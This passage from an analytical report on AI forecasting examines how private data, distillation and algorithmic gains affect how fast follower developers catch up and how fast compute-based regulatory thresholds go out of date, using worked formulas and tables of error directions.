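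Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project adds that developers could train on the experience of all their deployed agents, a source of data that grows as people use AI. This data might make up for models needing far more examples than people do. It would ease the shortage of real-world feedback in work that agents already do, such as programming, but a clinical trial would still take as long as before.

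These replies are most convincing where making data resembles writing software. AI agents increasingly have the engineering skill needed to build environments, so working copies of websites and office programs could multiply quickly. Tasks and graders may multiply more slowly, because in some fields checking an answer requires an expert or a real outcome. A forecast that applies one growth rate to all data will underestimate the growth of the copies or overestimate the growth of expert judgements.

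### Spread and catching up

Forecasts of how soon smaller developers can match today's leaders depend on who has access to each gain. Any developer can use a published optimiser within weeks. A private corpus is much harder to obtain, because a competitor would need the same licences, expert contractors and years of crawling, or have to steal a very large collection of files. Ho describes a worry that novices will have enough compute to train models that can help them develop biological weapons soon after leading models gain that ability. He adds the condition that other people can easily replicate the innovations, which they may not be able to do if most of the progress is in private data.

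A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If a follower has 1/k of the compute that a leading model took, and its software improves by a factor of s each year, it needs

t = ln k ÷ ln s

years to match that model. The table assumes that k = 100 and that the follower starts with the leader's methods and data. Its last column assumes that half of each year's log gain remains in private data, so that the follower's own rate is √s.

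| Yearly software gain (s) | Years to match if every gain spreads | Years to match if half the log gain stays private |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 16× | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 20× | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The two highest rates are the median estimate and the overall guess from Aaron Scher's 2025 study, as Epoch AI reports them. The guess has an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The same formula gives a follower almost seven years at 2× and less than a year at 200×.

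Scher chooses a level of capability, finds the models that reach it, and measures how quickly their training compute falls over time. The models can come from different developers. A later model that needs less compute may have benefited from a public method, its developer's private data or a larger model's outputs, and only the public method is certain to be available to everyone else.

Ho gives an extreme example of how differences between companies can look like progress over time. OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, came out roughly a month later and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million times, over a year. Ho doubts that the comparison reflects genuine progress. If OpenAI had better methods or data than xAI all along, the gap between the two companies doesn't measure how much the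 field advanced in that month.

Distillation lets followers gain from private data without seeing it, because a company that trains on a leading model's answers picks up some of what the model learned from paid experts and licensed archives. This brings the wait closer to the shorter times in the table, but only for capabilities the leader's model already has. Ho thinks fast software progress and perhaps a lot of distillation make it less surprising that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months. He also cites researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation does not fully explain how Chinese developers have been catching up.

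The gap between the best American and Chinese models is small, at least on public tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, after the two countries had exchanged the lead several times. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts the gap at about four months on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. Its authors suspect that the true gap is larger, because a four-month gap in August would have implied a Chinese model about as good as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and they did not think one existed.

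Narrow gaps like these don't show how the followers caught up. If they mostly used published methods, they should stay close as long as researchers keep publishing. If they relied on distillation, leading companies could slow them down by restricting access to their models or keeping the best ones for internal use.

### The ageing of compute thresholds

Software progress also changes what a fixed legal threshold covers. If a capability takes T operations to train today and software improves by a factor of s each year, after y years it takes

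T ÷ s^y

If training a model now takes 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold, and progress is 10× a year, a developer could train an equally capable model with 10^23 FLOP in two years. At 2× and 50× a year, the ends of Ho's 80% interval, the requirement would be 2.5 × 10^24 or 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The threshold would stop covering this level of capability in all three cases, but regulators can't tell from current estimates whether equally capable models will need a quarter of the threshold compute or 1/2,500 of it.

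The split between data and algorithms determines who can build such models. Suppose again that progress is 10× a year, and that half of the gain, on a log scale, comes from data that companies keep private. After two years, a leading company could match the old model with 10^23 FLOP, while a developer limited to public methods and data would need 10^24. A regulator who applied the full rate to everyone would overestimate how many small developers have the capability, and one who applied only the algorithmic rate would underestimate what leading companies could do below the threshold.

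The way a law counts compute can change how quickly its compute threshold becomes outdated. The European total usually includes the compute used to generate synthetic text, so when a student model trains on that text, the total falls by less than the student's own compute does. The total excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so distilling from an existing model lowers it much more than it would if that compute counted.

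A regulator who wants to keep covering the same capability would have to lower the threshold each year by the full rate of software progress, including progress from data, and would need an estimate of that rate. A regulator who wants to cover only the largest developers might have to raise the threshold as training budgets grow, but would need only a record of how much compute companies use.

### The direction of each error

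Some of these choices bias a forecast in a known direction, while others depend on how quickly data improves.

| Accounting choice | Forecast affected | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting the joint rate after data gains have slowed | Software progress and dates for new capabilities | Progress too fast, dates too early |
| Using an algorithms-only rate for all software progress | Software progress and dates for new capabilities | Progress too slow, dates too late |
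| Adding a data term to a rate that already includes data | Effective compute | Too high |
| Multiplying separate gains that overlap | Effective compute | Too high |
| Crediting researchers with gains from purchased data | Returns to research effort | Usually too high |
| Leaving out data gains that automated researchers could produce | Chance of a software intelligence explosion | Too low |
| Assuming that data keeps pace with algorithms | Speed of progress after automation | Too fast if people or real-world feedback limit data, too slow if automated data work is faster |
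| Assuming that every developer gets every gain | Time for followers to catch up | Too short |
| Treating private data as a complete barrier and ignoring distillation | Time for followers to catch up | Too long |
| Leaving a compute threshold fixed while software improves | Share of equally capable models that a law covers | Too high |
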